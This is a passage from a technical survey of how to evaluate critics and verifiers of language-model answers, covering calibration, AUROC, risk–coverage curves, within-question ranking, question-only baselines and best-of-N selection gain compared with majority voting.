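The first term of the Brier score measures miscalibration. The second is small only if nearly all or nearly none of the answers given the same predicted probability are correct, which requires the critic to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The Brier score therefore reflects both calibration and separation, and lower is better. A critic that always states the base rate π scores π(1 − π), which is a useful baseline.

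AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a developer can improve calibration without changing AUROC. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Audit-First VAPO*, had a language model answer 32 questions and then judge its own answers. Twenty-two answers finished within the length limit, and 10 of those were correct. The judgements had an AUROC of 0.708, equivalent to correctly ordering 85 of the 120 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. But their Brier score was 0.370, much worse than the 0.248 from always predicting the base rate. With a threshold of 0.5, the model classified 12 of the 22 answers correctly, as many as it would have by rejecting all of them.

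Hu and colleagues then converted the scores to new probabilities with a mapping fitted on separate data. The Brier score fell to 0.220, and AUROC stayed at 0.708. A different verifier did better on both measures when tested on the same answers, with a Brier score of 0.168 and an AUROC of 0.847. With so few answers, these figures only illustrate the principle, and a mapping fitted on one dataset may not suit another.

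*Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) shows the reverse case, good ranking with poor calibration. The models tested return a probability for each option on a fixed list without writing any text. The task was to choose the right diagnosis from 5 to 18 candidates, in 52 case descriptions where the list included it. The critic's score here is the probability the model gave to its chosen diagnosis.

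| Model | Accuracy | Mean probability | ECE | AUROC | Answers at 0.90 or above | Correct among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 40% | 0.73 | 0.331 | 0.811 | 15 | 11 |
| Clef | 60% | 0.62 | 0.066 | 0.800 | 5 | 5 |
| Jev 1.13 | 50% | 0.66 | 0.174 | 0.737 | 13 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 63% | 0.70 | 0.113 | 0.876 | 22 | 21 |

Microsoft-Decision-1 and Clef ranked their answers about equally well, but Microsoft-Decision-1 had five times the calibration error. A doctor who accepted its answers when it gave them a probability of 0.90 or above would expect at least 90% of them to be correct, but only 73% were. Clef's probabilities were the best calibrated in the table, but they seldom reached 0.90, so with the same threshold the doctor would have to review almost all of its answers. The samples are small, so the 95% interval for Microsoft-Decision-1's AUROC is wide, from 0.679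 to 0.922.

Calibration also depends on the task. On multiple-choice examination questions in the same specialty, Jev had an ECE of at most 0.030. Of the answers it gave a probability of 0.90 or above, 98.5% were correct on these questions, compared with 85% on the case descriptions. In 18 further cases, the list did not include the right diagnosis, but six of the nine model configurations still gave a listed diagnosis a probability of 0.90 or more in at least one case. The probabilities had to add up to one over the listed options, so the models could not assign any probability to all of them being wrong.

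### The risk–coverage curve

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk, the error rate among accepted answers, against coverage, the share of answers accepted. Each point gives the error rate among the highest-scoring answers, starting with the top one, then the top two, and so on. For the five answers above, these rates are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5. Their average, 0.30, is a simple estimate of the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better. Selective risk is one minus precision, so this curve shows the same error rates as the precision–recall curve, but it plots them against the share of all answers accepted instead of the share of correct answers accepted.

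An incorrect answer near the top of the ranking counts towards almost every error rate in the average, so AURC penalises confident mistakes heavily. It also depends strongly on the base rate π. A random critic has an AURC of about 1 − π. Even a perfect critic has an AURC above zero, because the average includes error rates at high coverage, where incorrect answers are accepted too. With many answers, this minimum is 1 − π + π ln π, which is 0.15 at a base rate of 0.5. An AURC of 0.10 is therefore impossible if the generator is right half the time, and is no better than chance if it is right 90% of the time.

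### When the measures disagree

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, applied several of these measures to the same confidence signals. Five models with up to 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Each model chose the option with the highest average log probability per token. The first signal was that option's probability after the averages were converted to probabilities that sum to one across the options. The second was self-verification, in which the same model gave its chosen answer a P(True) score. The third used each option's total log probability instead of the average. This sometimes changed the chosen answer, so Phalod evaluated the third signal on the answers chosen by total log probability.

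The results for Qwen-7B, the strongest self-verifier, were as follows.

| Measure | ARC: average | ARC: self-verification | ARC: total | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: self-verification | TruthfulQA: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| AURC | 0.364 | 0.143 | 0.154 | 0.416 | 0.371 | 0.266 |
| ECE | 0.166 | 0.239 | 0.155 | 0.123 | 0.351 | 0.252 |
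| Brier score | 0.268 | 0.238 | 0.204 | 0.260 | 0.363 | 0.271 |
| Coverage at 10% error | 0.9% | 46.3% | 33.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 11.8% |

On ARC, self-verification ranked answers far better than average log probability did. A user who tolerates a 10% error rate could accept 46% of the answers with self-verification, compared with fewer than 1% with average log probability. But self-verification had a higher calibration error, so its scores would need rescaling before anyone could use them as probabilities.

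The TruthfulQA results show why AUROC alone is not enough. Self-verification raised AUROC from 0.593 to 0.667, with a 95% interval for the improvement that excluded zero, and AURC also improved. But the gain was useless to anyone with a 10% error limit, because coverage at that limit stayed below 0.5%. Calibration got worse, with ECE nearly tripling. Phalod chose the thresholds for these coverage figures using the test answers, so a threshold fixed in advance could do even worse.

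For two smaller models on ARC, AUROC and AURC ranked self-verification and total log probability in opposite orders. With Phi-2, self-verification had a better AUROC (0.759 against 0.693) but a worse AURC (0.275 against 0.233), and the same reversal occurred with Qwen-1.5B. This is probably largely because the answers scored by total log probability were more accurate to begin with. Among the 80% of Phi-2's answers with the most confidence by total log probability, 32.7% were wrong. Even if all the others were wrong, the overall error rate would be 46.2%, slightly below the 46.6% for the answers that self-verification had to judge. A user choosing between complete systems should count this advantage, which AURC includes, but someone comparing critics should have them score the same answers.

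The wider results for self-verification were mixed. On TruthfulQA, TinyLlama's AUROC fell from 0.562 to 0.363, well below chance. Phalod reasonably concludes that developers should test self-verification on their own task before relying on it.

### Which measure for which decision

| Decision | Measure | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Compare how well critics rank answers, with no particular use in mind | AUROC | Both critics score the same answers |
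| Decide whether a given threshold is safe enough | Precision at that threshold | The base rate matches the one in use |
| Choose a critic that will accept only a few top answers | Precision at the planned number of answers, or AUPRC if that number is unknown | Both critics face the same base rate |
| Find how many answers one can accept within an error limit | Coverage at that error rate | The threshold comes from separate data |
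| Compare systems that may decline to answer, over a range of coverages | AURC | Both systems face the same questions |
| Set a threshold from the costs of errors, or show users a probability | ECE, with the Brier score against its base-rate reference | The labelled answers come from the intended task |

The table leaves out the choice among several answers to one question, because evaluators usually compute all these measures over many questions together.

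## Ranking answers to different questions and to the same question

Best-of-N selection uses only the order in which the classifier ranks answers to the same question. But in a test with more than a hundred questions, pairs of answers to the same question usually make up less than 1% of the correct–incorrect pairs in a pooled AUROC.

### Splitting the pooled AUROC

Suppose question q has c_q correct answers and w_q incorrect ones. It contributes c_q × w_q pairs in which both answers are its own. Let λ be the share of all correct–incorrect pairs that are same-question pairs:

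λ = Σ c_q w_q / (Σ c_q × Σ w_q)

The pooled AUROC is a weighted average of the AUROCs over same-question and different-question pairs:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUROC

This is exact if the within-question AUROC gives every same-question pair equal weight.

The twelve invented answers that critics A and B scored earlier make 36 pairs. Ten of these are same-question pairs, so λ is 0.28.

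| Critic | Within-question | Between-question | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 10 (0.50) | 21 of 26 (0.81) | 0.72 |
| B | 10 of 10 (1.00) | 9 of 26 (0.35) | 0.53 |

By pooled AUROC, critic A is clearly better and critic B is barely above chance, the reverse of their order in best-of-4.

The share λ falls quickly as a test grows. If all M questions have the same number of answers, and p_q is the share of question q's answers that are correct, then

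λ = (1/M) × (average of p_q(1 − p_q)) / (π(1 − π))

The average in this formula is largest, at π(1 − π), when all questions are equally hard. So λ can't exceed 1/M, which is 0.2% for 500 questions. Going from ten answers per question to a hundred hardly changes λ, because the numbers of same-question and different-question pairs grow by about the same factor.

### One answer per question

If each question has only one answer, every product c_q w_q is zero, so the test contains no same-question pairs and λ is 0. The pooled AUROC then measures only between-question ranking. The within-question AUROC is undefined, not 0.5, because there are no pairs to compute it from. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, calls one answer per question the standard design for studies that predict correctness from hidden states, and Cacioli's test of stated confidence also used it.

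A high AUROC is hard to interpret when the test compares answers to different questions. Suppose a critic scores a correct answer to one question above an incorrect answer to another. The critic may have detected a mistake in the incorrect answer, or it may give low scores to any answer to a hard question, and the pair raises AUROC by the same amount either way.

To test whether a critic can judge answers rather than just questions, an evaluator can sample several answers to each question or compare the critic with a question-only baseline, which sees the question or its difficulty but not the particular answer. The baseline gives all answers to a question the same score, so every same-question pair is a tie and its within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5. If a critic can't beat a good question-only baseline, its pooled AUROC is not evidence that it can judge answers.

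Zhou and colleagues give an example of how well such a baseline can do. The generator writes ten answers to an easy question, nine of them correct, and ten to a hard question, one of them correct. Every answer to the easy question scores 1 and every answer to the hard question scores 0. The ten correct and ten incorrect answers make 100 pairs:

- In 81 pairs, a correct answer to the easy question outscores an incorrect answer to the hard one.
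- In one pair, the only incorrect answer to the easy question outscores the only correct answer to the hard one.
- The other 18 are same-question pairs. All are tied, so they count as 9.

The pooled AUROC is 90/100, or 0.9, and the within-question AUROC is 0.5. Using these scores to choose among ten answers to the hard question would be no better than picking one at random.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that made ten attempts at each of two bugs in Django, a web framework. It fixed one bug nine times and the other once, so scoring each attempt by its bug's success rate gives the same AUROCs, 0.9 across all twenty attempts and 0.5 among attempts at the same bug.

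Perfectly calibrated confidence scores can still be useless for choosing between answers to the same question. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, imagine a model that answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. If every answer to an easy question gets a confidence of 0.95 and every answer to a hard one gets 0.05, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but correct and incorrect answers to the same question get the same score.

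### Token certainty on real questions

Zhou and colleagues tested how closely real confidence scores resemble this example. They took 512 responses from each of five reasoning models to every question in three benchmarks: the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 questions per edition, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. For each response, they averaged each of four measures of certainty over the tokens. One measure was the logit gap, the log probability of the most likely next token minus that of the twentieth most likely. The results for the logit gap, averaged over the benchmarks, were as follows.

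| Generator | Same-question pairs | Different-question pairs | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.633 | 0.869 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.642 | 0.848 | 0.846 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.619 | 0.839 | 0.836 |
| Gemma4-26B | 0.498 | 0.766 | 0.763 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.526 | 0.686 | 0.684 |
| Average | 0.583 | 0.801 | 0.799 |

On average, 99.05% of the pairs came from different questions, so the pooled AUROC is almost the same as the AUROC for different-question pairs. For Gemma4-26B, the logit gap had a pooled AUROC of 0.763 but ordered right and wrong responses to the same question no better than chance. Different-question pairs were in the right order more often than same-question pairs in all 60 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 47 of them.

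Some of this difference comes from questions that a model always or never answers correctly, which add many pairs of responses to different questions but no pairs to the same question. Zhou and colleagues examined the effect of these questions with a related measure, the chance that the question with the higher accuracy also has the higher average certainty. For the logit gap, this was 0.740, compared with a within-question AUROC of 0.615 when all questions have equal weight. Keeping only questions with both right and wrong responses lowered the first figure to 0.666, and the 95% interval for its remaining difference from the within-question AUROC was −0.007 to 0.112. Among questions that a model sometimes but not always gets right, the logit gap may be only slightly better at ranking questions than at ranking responses to the same question.

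AUROC also depends on which part of the response the evaluator scores. Over the first 1,000 tokens, the logit gap had a within-question AUROC of 0.500, but it ranked questions by accuracy almost as well as the gap over the full response did (0.723 against 0.740). Over the last 1,000 tokens, the within-question AUROC was 0.626. Certainty early in a response therefore depends mostly on the question, while certainty near the end also gives a little information about whether that particular response is correct.

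### Averaging over questions

Medical statisticians met the same problem with patients from different hospitals. In *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014) studied a model that predicts death after brain injury, using 2,081 patients in 35 European centres. They recommend measuring how well a model ranks patients within a centre when doctors will use it to decide whom to treat there. But the average of this measure across centres depended heavily on the weights, and was 0.75 when every centre counted equally and 0.84 when centres with more precise estimates counted for more.

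Questions can also be weighted equally or by their number of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Equal weights suit best-of-N, which returns one answer to each question. The decomposition requires pair weights, which favour questions that the generator gets right about half the time. For Gemma4-26B's logit gap, the within-question AUROC was 0.568 with equal weights and 0.498 with pair weights, so a paper that reports only one of these figures should specify the weighting.

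Only questions with both correct and incorrect answers count under either scheme. If the generator is right with probability p, the chance of getting at least one of each in k attempts is 1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.9, this is 34% with four attempts and 65% with ten. A test on easy questions can therefore contain thousands of answers but few questions that count. Leaving out the other questions does no harm when the aim is selection, because their sampled answers are either all correct or all incorrect.

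Taubenfeld and colleagues tested whether a within-question measure predicts anything useful. On nine models and four benchmarks, they compared four ways of obtaining a confidence score by how much each improved a weighted vote. They measured the improvement as the saving in responses from using a weighted vote over ten responses instead of the plain majority vote needed to match it.

| Confidence score | ECE after rescaling | Same-question pairs in the right order | Saving in responses |
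|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, yes or no | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Response probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated score was the least useful, and the within-question measure ranked all four methods correctly by usefulness. This result supports the measure, but with only four methods and two nearly equal savings, it doesn't show how precisely the measure predicts a gain.

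### What a question-only baseline can reach

Bulut measured how high a pooled AUROC can go without any information from the answer being scored. The data were 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems. Bulut scored each solution by the share of the model's other solutions to the same problem that were correct. For 92% of the problems, each solution had only one other to compare with, so its score was 1 or 0. The method used neither the text of the problem nor that of the solution, yet its AUROC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 published for probes on hidden states. On 64 GPQA-Diamond questions with 256 answers each from Llama-3.3-70B, the same method reached 0.917.

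This predictor uses the correctness labels of other attempts, which a probe doesn't have. The result therefore shows how much difficulty alone could explain, not whether any particular probe relies on it. The score also varies slightly within a question because it leaves out the solution's own label. If three of four solutions are correct, each correct one scores 2/3 and the incorrect one scores 1, so every same-question pair is in the wrong order. The right reference for a predictor with no information about the answer is still 0.5.

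To find out what a real probe relies on, Bulut rebuilt one that David described in 2025, which predicts success from the hidden states of the first four reasoning tokens. David used one solution per problem and reported an AUROC of 0.84. Bulut used a public collection with 256 solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to each of 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The rebuilt probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849 on eight solutions per problem.

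Bulut then tested how well the same probe ranked solutions to the same problem, using all 256 solutions to each of the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong ones. The within-question AUROC, weighting each problem by its number of failures, was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527). Weighting by the number of right-wrong pairs gave 0.515. Both are indistinguishable from chance, as were the results at nine later points up to 512 tokens. The pooled and within-question figures come from different samples, but the 22 problems held 94% of all the failures, so any signal about individual attempts would have to appear in them.

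The pooled AUROC fell too, to 0.586 after 16 tokens and about 0.55 from 32 tokens onwards. Bulut's explanation is that the first hidden states still contain information about the prompt, which fades as the model writes. This fits the results well, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

Bulut also ran a test with rules fixed before anyone saw the results. It used 89 MATH problems and two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, with 17 problems set aside for a single final evaluation. The question-only baseline used the problem's official difficulty level, topic and five text statistics, along with the identity of the model. The fuller predictor added fifteen summaries of the first 512 tokens, such as the average uncertainty about the next token and how much the hidden state changed between consecutive tokens. To pass, the fuller predictor had to improve AUROC over the baseline,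 and the 95% interval for the improvement had to exclude zero.

The test across different questions failed. AUROC for predicting whether an attempt would succeed rose from 0.83 to 0.85, with an interval for the gain from −0.054 to 0.167. AUROC for predicting whether fresh attempts with a smaller token budget would usually solve the problem fell from 0.88 to 0.78. The first interval comes from only 33 attempts and includes gains that would matter in practice, so this test is much weaker evidence than the within-question result. For one of the two models, the baseline was already perfect on the test problems, so no improvement was possible.

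The within-question test covers only one 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Bulut computed the hidden states with a compressed copy of that model, whose most likely token matched the recorded one 90.6% of the time. The probe also stops at 512 tokens, well before most solutions reach an answer. Zhang and colleagues' probes use hidden states from just after the model states an intermediate answer, where a signal is more plausible. Bulut predicts that a question-only baseline would also account for much of these probes' AUROC, but did not test this.

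Other studies control partly for difficulty. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) groups MATH problems by their five official difficulty levels for each of three models. A probe had a higher AUROC than a prompted judge in all 15 groups, by 0.021 to 0.188. The probe's lead is therefore not confined to easy problems, but problems at the same level still differ in difficulty, and nearly all the pairs of correct and incorrect answers that AUROC compares still come from different problems. Differences in difficulty can affect AUROC even more when benchmarks are mixed. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), scoring every task by the average difficulty of its benchmark was enough to reach an AUROC of 0.806.

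In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) list some of the cues that make question-only prediction work. For example, a model may be good at science and bad at history, and it can get half of all yes-or-no questions right by guessing. They propose subtracting the performance of a predictor that has only such cues, and treating the remainder as the model's awareness of its own knowledge. But their predictors run before the model answers. Beyond these cues, they may detect that the model doesn't know a certain fact, but they would give the same score to every answer the model might then give.

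### Evidence of a signal within questions

Critics may still be able to rank answers to the same question. After finding no average effect, Bulut looked for one that the original probe could have missed. He subtracted each problem's average hidden state before training, which removed differences between problems, so the probe could learn only from differences between attempts at the same problem. Its within-question AUROC was still at chance after four tokens, but rose to 0.556 after 32 (interval 0.522 to 0.588) and then stayed between 0.52 and 0.54.

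Separate probes for each problem showed that this small average hides large differences between problems. In three of the 22 problems, which had only 84 of the 2,178 failures, the AUROC after four tokens was between 0.78 and 0.92. In two of these three, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model had answered with little reasoning. On the problems that the model usually failed, the probes detected no signal. Bulut ran these checks after seeing the main results, so they need repeating on new data.

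*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (by Kirin) reports a stronger signal. The generator, Ouro-RLTT, is a looped model that runs its 48 layers four times per token. It answered 1,164 synthetic logic questions four times each. The probe used hidden states from the first 48 tokens of each answer, excluding answers that had already stated a conclusion by then.

Across questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.683, almost the same as the 0.681 of a baseline that used token probabilities and features of the question. But when comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. Across all 237 available pairs, probes that had not trained on the question scored the correct answer higher 71% of the time.

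Much of this signal came from which answer reached its conclusion first. The incorrect answer did so in 185 of the 237 pairs, and the probe ordered 76% of those correctly, compared with 52% of the other 52 pairs. A simple word-frequency classifier using the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe, ordering 75% of the held-out pairs correctly, so the hidden states weren't needed to find the signal. On these questions, as on two of Bulut's three problems, the model seems to rush to a conclusion when it answers incorrectly. Detecting this is useful for choosing an answer, but it is a much narrower ability than recognising faulty reasoning.

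The result also did not clearly generalise. The probe ordered 53% of 253 pairs correctly on GSM8K, and 57% of 102 pairs on a sibling model. Both intervals include chance, but they are also consistent with a modest effect.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tried to predict which runs would fail when agents work through a task over many turns. They found that how well predictors ranked runs of the same task depended on the model that generated the runs and on how far the runs had gone. On 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, predictors that used the first two to twenty turns had pooled AUROCs of about 0.66 to 0.67, but their within-task AUROCs were between 0.49 and 0.50. With three older Llama-3 models, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, among runs that all lasted at least ten turns.

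In another collection with 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Weak agents probably fail in more obvious ways, such as repeating the same error. The models also differ in other ways, so this is only a correlation, but it is a reason to doubt that a critic validated on a weak generator will work on a strong one.

### When ranking questions is enough

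A system that routes each question to a cheap or an expensive model, or decides whether to attempt it at all, must choose before any model has answered, so only a between-question signal can help. Routing also requires knowing whether the expensive model would do better. On 500 software tasks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.863 between the success rates of two models. Many tasks were hard for both, and switching models on those tasks would achieve little.

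A between-question signal can also determine how many samples each question gets. Zhou and colleagues stopped sampling a question once 32 responses had a high enough average logit gap over their first 1,000 tokens, or after 256 responses, so harder questions got more samples. Compared with always drawing 256, this generated 82% fewer tokens and lowered majority-vote accuracy only from 78.71% to 78.44%. Weighting the votes by certainty over the last 500 tokens, where the within-question signal is stronger, raised accuracy to 79.54%.

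Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues instead used difficulty to choose which tasks to work on. They wanted to solve as many tasks as possible with a fixed number of tokens, so they favoured those with a high estimated chance of success per token. In a replay of one agent's recorded runs with a budget of 2 million tokens, this method solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 when the agent took the tasks in turn and 173 with perfect knowledge of success rates. The simulation took each task's average token use from the full record, which a real user wouldn't have, so the gain in practice would probably be smaller.

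A predictor used to stop runs that seem likely to fail may have to compare attempts at the same task, because the alternative to continuing a run may be another attempt at that task. In replays with a second agent, using an early failure predictor to stop runs did no better than taking the tasks in turn. Adding the predictor to the allocation by difficulty didn't help either. With simulated predictors of known quality, stopping early helped only when within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 for a budget of 10 million tokens and 0.93 for 5 million. The real early predictors reached 0.50 to 0.55.

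A critic that tracks only question difficulty can also help a system accept or reject single answers. But if a question-only baseline performs equally well, the system could decline hard questions before generating an answer.

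## What selection gain measures

The most direct way to test a critic that chooses among answers is to count how often its chosen answer is correct. To interpret that count, an evaluator also needs to know how accurate the same samples would be without the critic and with a perfect one.

### Gain, ceiling and recovery

Suppose a generator writes N answers to each question. Picking one of them at random gives the generator's average accuracy. A perfect critic finds a correct answer whenever there is one, so its accuracy is the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the N. This is the oracle ceiling, also called pass@N. The other two measures follow from these:

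selection gain = critic's accuracy − accuracy of a random pick

recovery = selection gain / (oracle ceiling − accuracy of a random pick)

In the example with twelve invented answers, a random pick was correct half the time, and every question had at least one correct answer, so the ceiling was 100%. Critic B chose a correct answer for all three questions, so its gain was 50 percentage points and its recovery was 100%. Critic A chose a correct answer for only one, so its gain was −17 points and its recovery was −33%.

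Recovery should be calculated from averages over all questions, because the ratio for a single question is 0/0 when its answers are all right or all wrong. Such questions add nothing to the numerator or the denominator, so excluding them doesn't change recovery, but it does change the average gain. If only half the questions have both right and wrong answers, the average gain on those questions is twice the average gain on the full set.

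Saad-Falcon and colleagues instead report the generation–verification gap, which is the oracle ceiling minus the accuracy that a selection method reaches. To narrow this gap, they built Weaver, which combines 33 prompted judges and reward models (models trained to score responses). Weaver estimates each one's accuracy, mainly from how often they agree with one another, and gives more weight to the more accurate ones. It needs correctness labels for only about 1% of the questions. The results below are averages over four benchmarks, with 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B. The first answer serves as the random pick.

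| Method | Accuracy | Gain (points) | Recovery | Remaining gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% | 0 | 0% | 23.5 |
| Ten reward models, equal weights | 69.1% | 0.7 | 3% | 22.8 |
| Majority vote | 72.2% | 3.8 | 16% | 19.7 |
| Top-ranked single reward model | 72.7% | 4.3 | 18% | 19.2 |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 19.3 | 82% | 4.2 |
| Perfect critic | 91.9% | 23.5 | 100% | 0 |

The single reward model scored highest on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, but recovered less than a fifth of the possible gain. It beat the majority vote on average, but on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 it reached 78.2%, compared with 83.0% for the vote and 78.0% for the first answer.

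The ceiling can be a harsh standard because it also counts lucky guesses. A generator that picks at random among four options will almost always produce at least one correct answer in 100 attempts, but only a critic that can already answer the question could identify it.

### Estimating the gain from a fixed pool

An evaluator can draw one pool of n answers per question and average over every possible subset of N answers. *WebGPT* (2021) used this method for a model that answers questions by browsing the web. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the alternative, drawing N new answers for every trial, as very wasteful, since each value of N then needs its own answers.

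Nobody has to list the subsets. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, gives the formula for image generators, and it works equally well for text. The answers are ranked by score, with the highest first. The critic picks the answer at rank j if the subset contains that answer and none of the j − 1 answers above it. The subset's other N − 1 members must then come from the n − j answers below. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, the chance of this is

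C(n − j, N − 1) / C(n, N)

The critic's expected accuracy is the sum of these chances over the correct answers. If c of the n answers are correct, the oracle ceiling is 1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N).

Suppose the five answers from the ROC example all belong to one question. From highest score to lowest, they are correct, incorrect, correct, correct and incorrect. For N = 2 there are ten subsets, and the critic's probabilities of picking each answer, in the same order, are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Its accuracy is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.6 for a random pick. Only one of the ten subsets has no correct answer, so the ceiling is 0.9 and recovery is 0.1/0.3, or 33%. For N = 3 the critic's accuracy is still 0.7, but the ceiling rises to 1, so recovery falls to 25%.

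When several answers have the same score, each gets the average label of the tied group, which is equivalent to breaking ties randomly. When N equals n, there is only one subset, so each question's result depends on a single chosen answer and is noisier. The formula removes the noise from drawing subsets, but not the uncertainty from the limited number of questions. Bhatnagar and Landesberg therefore compute their intervals by resampling whole questions.

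The labels must not come from the scores used for selection. The highest of several noisy scores is high partly by luck, so reusing it to evaluate the winner can overstate the winner's quality (Shah and Li, 2026, *Holdout Best-of-N*). A separate judge can still make the same mistakes as the critic that made the selection. Bhatnagar used a critic to pick the best of 16 images from a base model and compared it with a single image from a version with further training. People judged the selected images correct 5.5 percentage points less often than the images from the further-trained version. An automatic judge of the same kind as the critic found no difference, because it accepted more of the critic's mistakes.

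### Critics and majority votes

A random pick is a weak baseline. Anyone who has sampled N answers can also take a majority vote, which returns the most common final answer and needs almost no extra computation. In the invented example below, a critic's choice is correct more often than a random pick but less often than the majority vote.

| Question | Correct answer | Five sampled answers | Majority vote | Critic's pick |
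|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 10 | 12 (right) | 12 (right) |
| 2 | 7 | 7, 7, 7, 9, 9 | 7 (right) | 9 (wrong) |
| 3 | 30 | 30, 30, 30, 25, 36 | 30 (right) | 30 (right) |
| 4 | 8 | 8, 8, 6, 10, 16 | 8 (right) | 6 (wrong) |
| 5 | 45 | 45, 54, 54, 54, 50 | 54 (wrong) | 45 (right) |

Thirteen of the 25 answers are correct, so a random pick has an accuracy of 52%. The critic reaches 60%, a gain of 8 points and a recovery of 17%. The vote reaches 80%, a gain of 28 points and a recovery of 58%. The vote succeeds on question 4, which has only two correct answers, because the three wrong answers all differ. Question 5 is the only question where the critic finds a correct answer and the vote does not. A paper that compared this critic only with a random pick would report an improvement, even though a user would do better with the vote.

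An average can hide such differences between datasets as well as between questions. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), a critic chose among eight answers that a Llama model gave to each logical reasoning question. The critic was more accurate than majority voting on three of the seven datasets. The paper reports average accuracies of 59.1% for the critic and 57.4% for the vote, but the seven accuracies it lists for the vote average 60.9%, so voting did better overall if the datasets are weighted equally.

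Majority voting needs final answers that a program can match, which rules out essays and most code. It also fails when the generator's most common answer is wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that on one set of hard science questions, a vote over 64 answers from a small Qwen model was very slightly less accurate than a single answer. For a small Llama model, the vote raised accuracy from about 25% to 30%.

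An evaluator should also try a trivial rule, such as returning the shortest answer. If wrong answers tend to be long because the model tried one idea after another, this rule will produce a gain without judging the reasoning. A critic whose gain is no larger than the rule's may have learned only to measure length.

### Where a critic adds something to voting

Korman (2026) made all of these comparisons in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*. The critic is an "inverse" model, trained to write the generator's reasoning from the question and the answer. Its score for a response is the average log probability it assigns to the response's reasoning, given the question and the response's answer. Training also raised this score for responses with correct answers and lowered it for responses with incorrect ones.

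The generator was Qwen3-0.6B, a small model already trained with reinforcement learning on each task. The tasks were GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school mathematics problems, and Countdown, which asks for an arithmetic expression that combines four given numbers to reach a target. Korman kept only questions with both right and wrong answers among 32 samples, so the oracle ceiling is 100%.

| Selection rule | Countdown | GSM8K |
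|---|---|---|
| Inverse model | 96.9% | 76.5% |
| Majority vote | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| Shortest reasoning | 86.9% | 69.9% |
| Generator's own confidence | 75.7% | 63.1% |
| Random pick | 56.1% | 63.8% |

On Countdown, a length rule that returns the response with the shortest reasoning recovered 70% of the possible gain, and the inverse model recovered 93%. The critic led the best alternative by 10 points, but this lead would have been 21.2 points if the comparison had omitted the length rule. On GSM8K, the critic's lead of 1.1 points over the vote was within the noise.

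Korman then split the questions by whether most of the 32 samples were correct.

| Questions | Number | Inverse model | Majority vote | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, correct answers in the minority | 1,387 | 92.9% | 38.8% | 19.6% |
| Countdown, correct answers in the majority | 2,096 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 81.6% |
| GSM8K, correct answers in the minority | 141 | 38.3% | 19.3% | 21.7% |
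| GSM8K, correct answers in the majority | 331 | 92.7% | 99.7% | 84.8% |

The critic's advantage over voting comes almost entirely from questions that the generator usually gets wrong. When most samples are right, the vote is nearly perfect and the critic can only match it or do worse. On GSM8K, the critic solved about 27 questions that the vote would have missed and lost about 23 that the vote would have solved, so its overall lead was small. A user can't pick the better method for each question, because without labels they don't know whether the generator usually gets that question right.

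Contrary to Korman's claim, the Countdown figures show that voting can beat a random pick even when correct answers are in the minority. If the wrong answers are scattered, the correct answer can still be the most common one, as in question 4 of the invented example.

The Countdown result is impressive as a test of the method, but the task doesn't need a critic, because a program can check an expression by doing the arithmetic. GSM8K is closer to the situations where people would use one. The critic's clearest advantage there was with few samples, since it can accept the first answer, while a vote needs several before one has a lead. With early stopping, the critic reached 74.7% after about two samples per question, compared with 69.4% for a vote that also stopped early.

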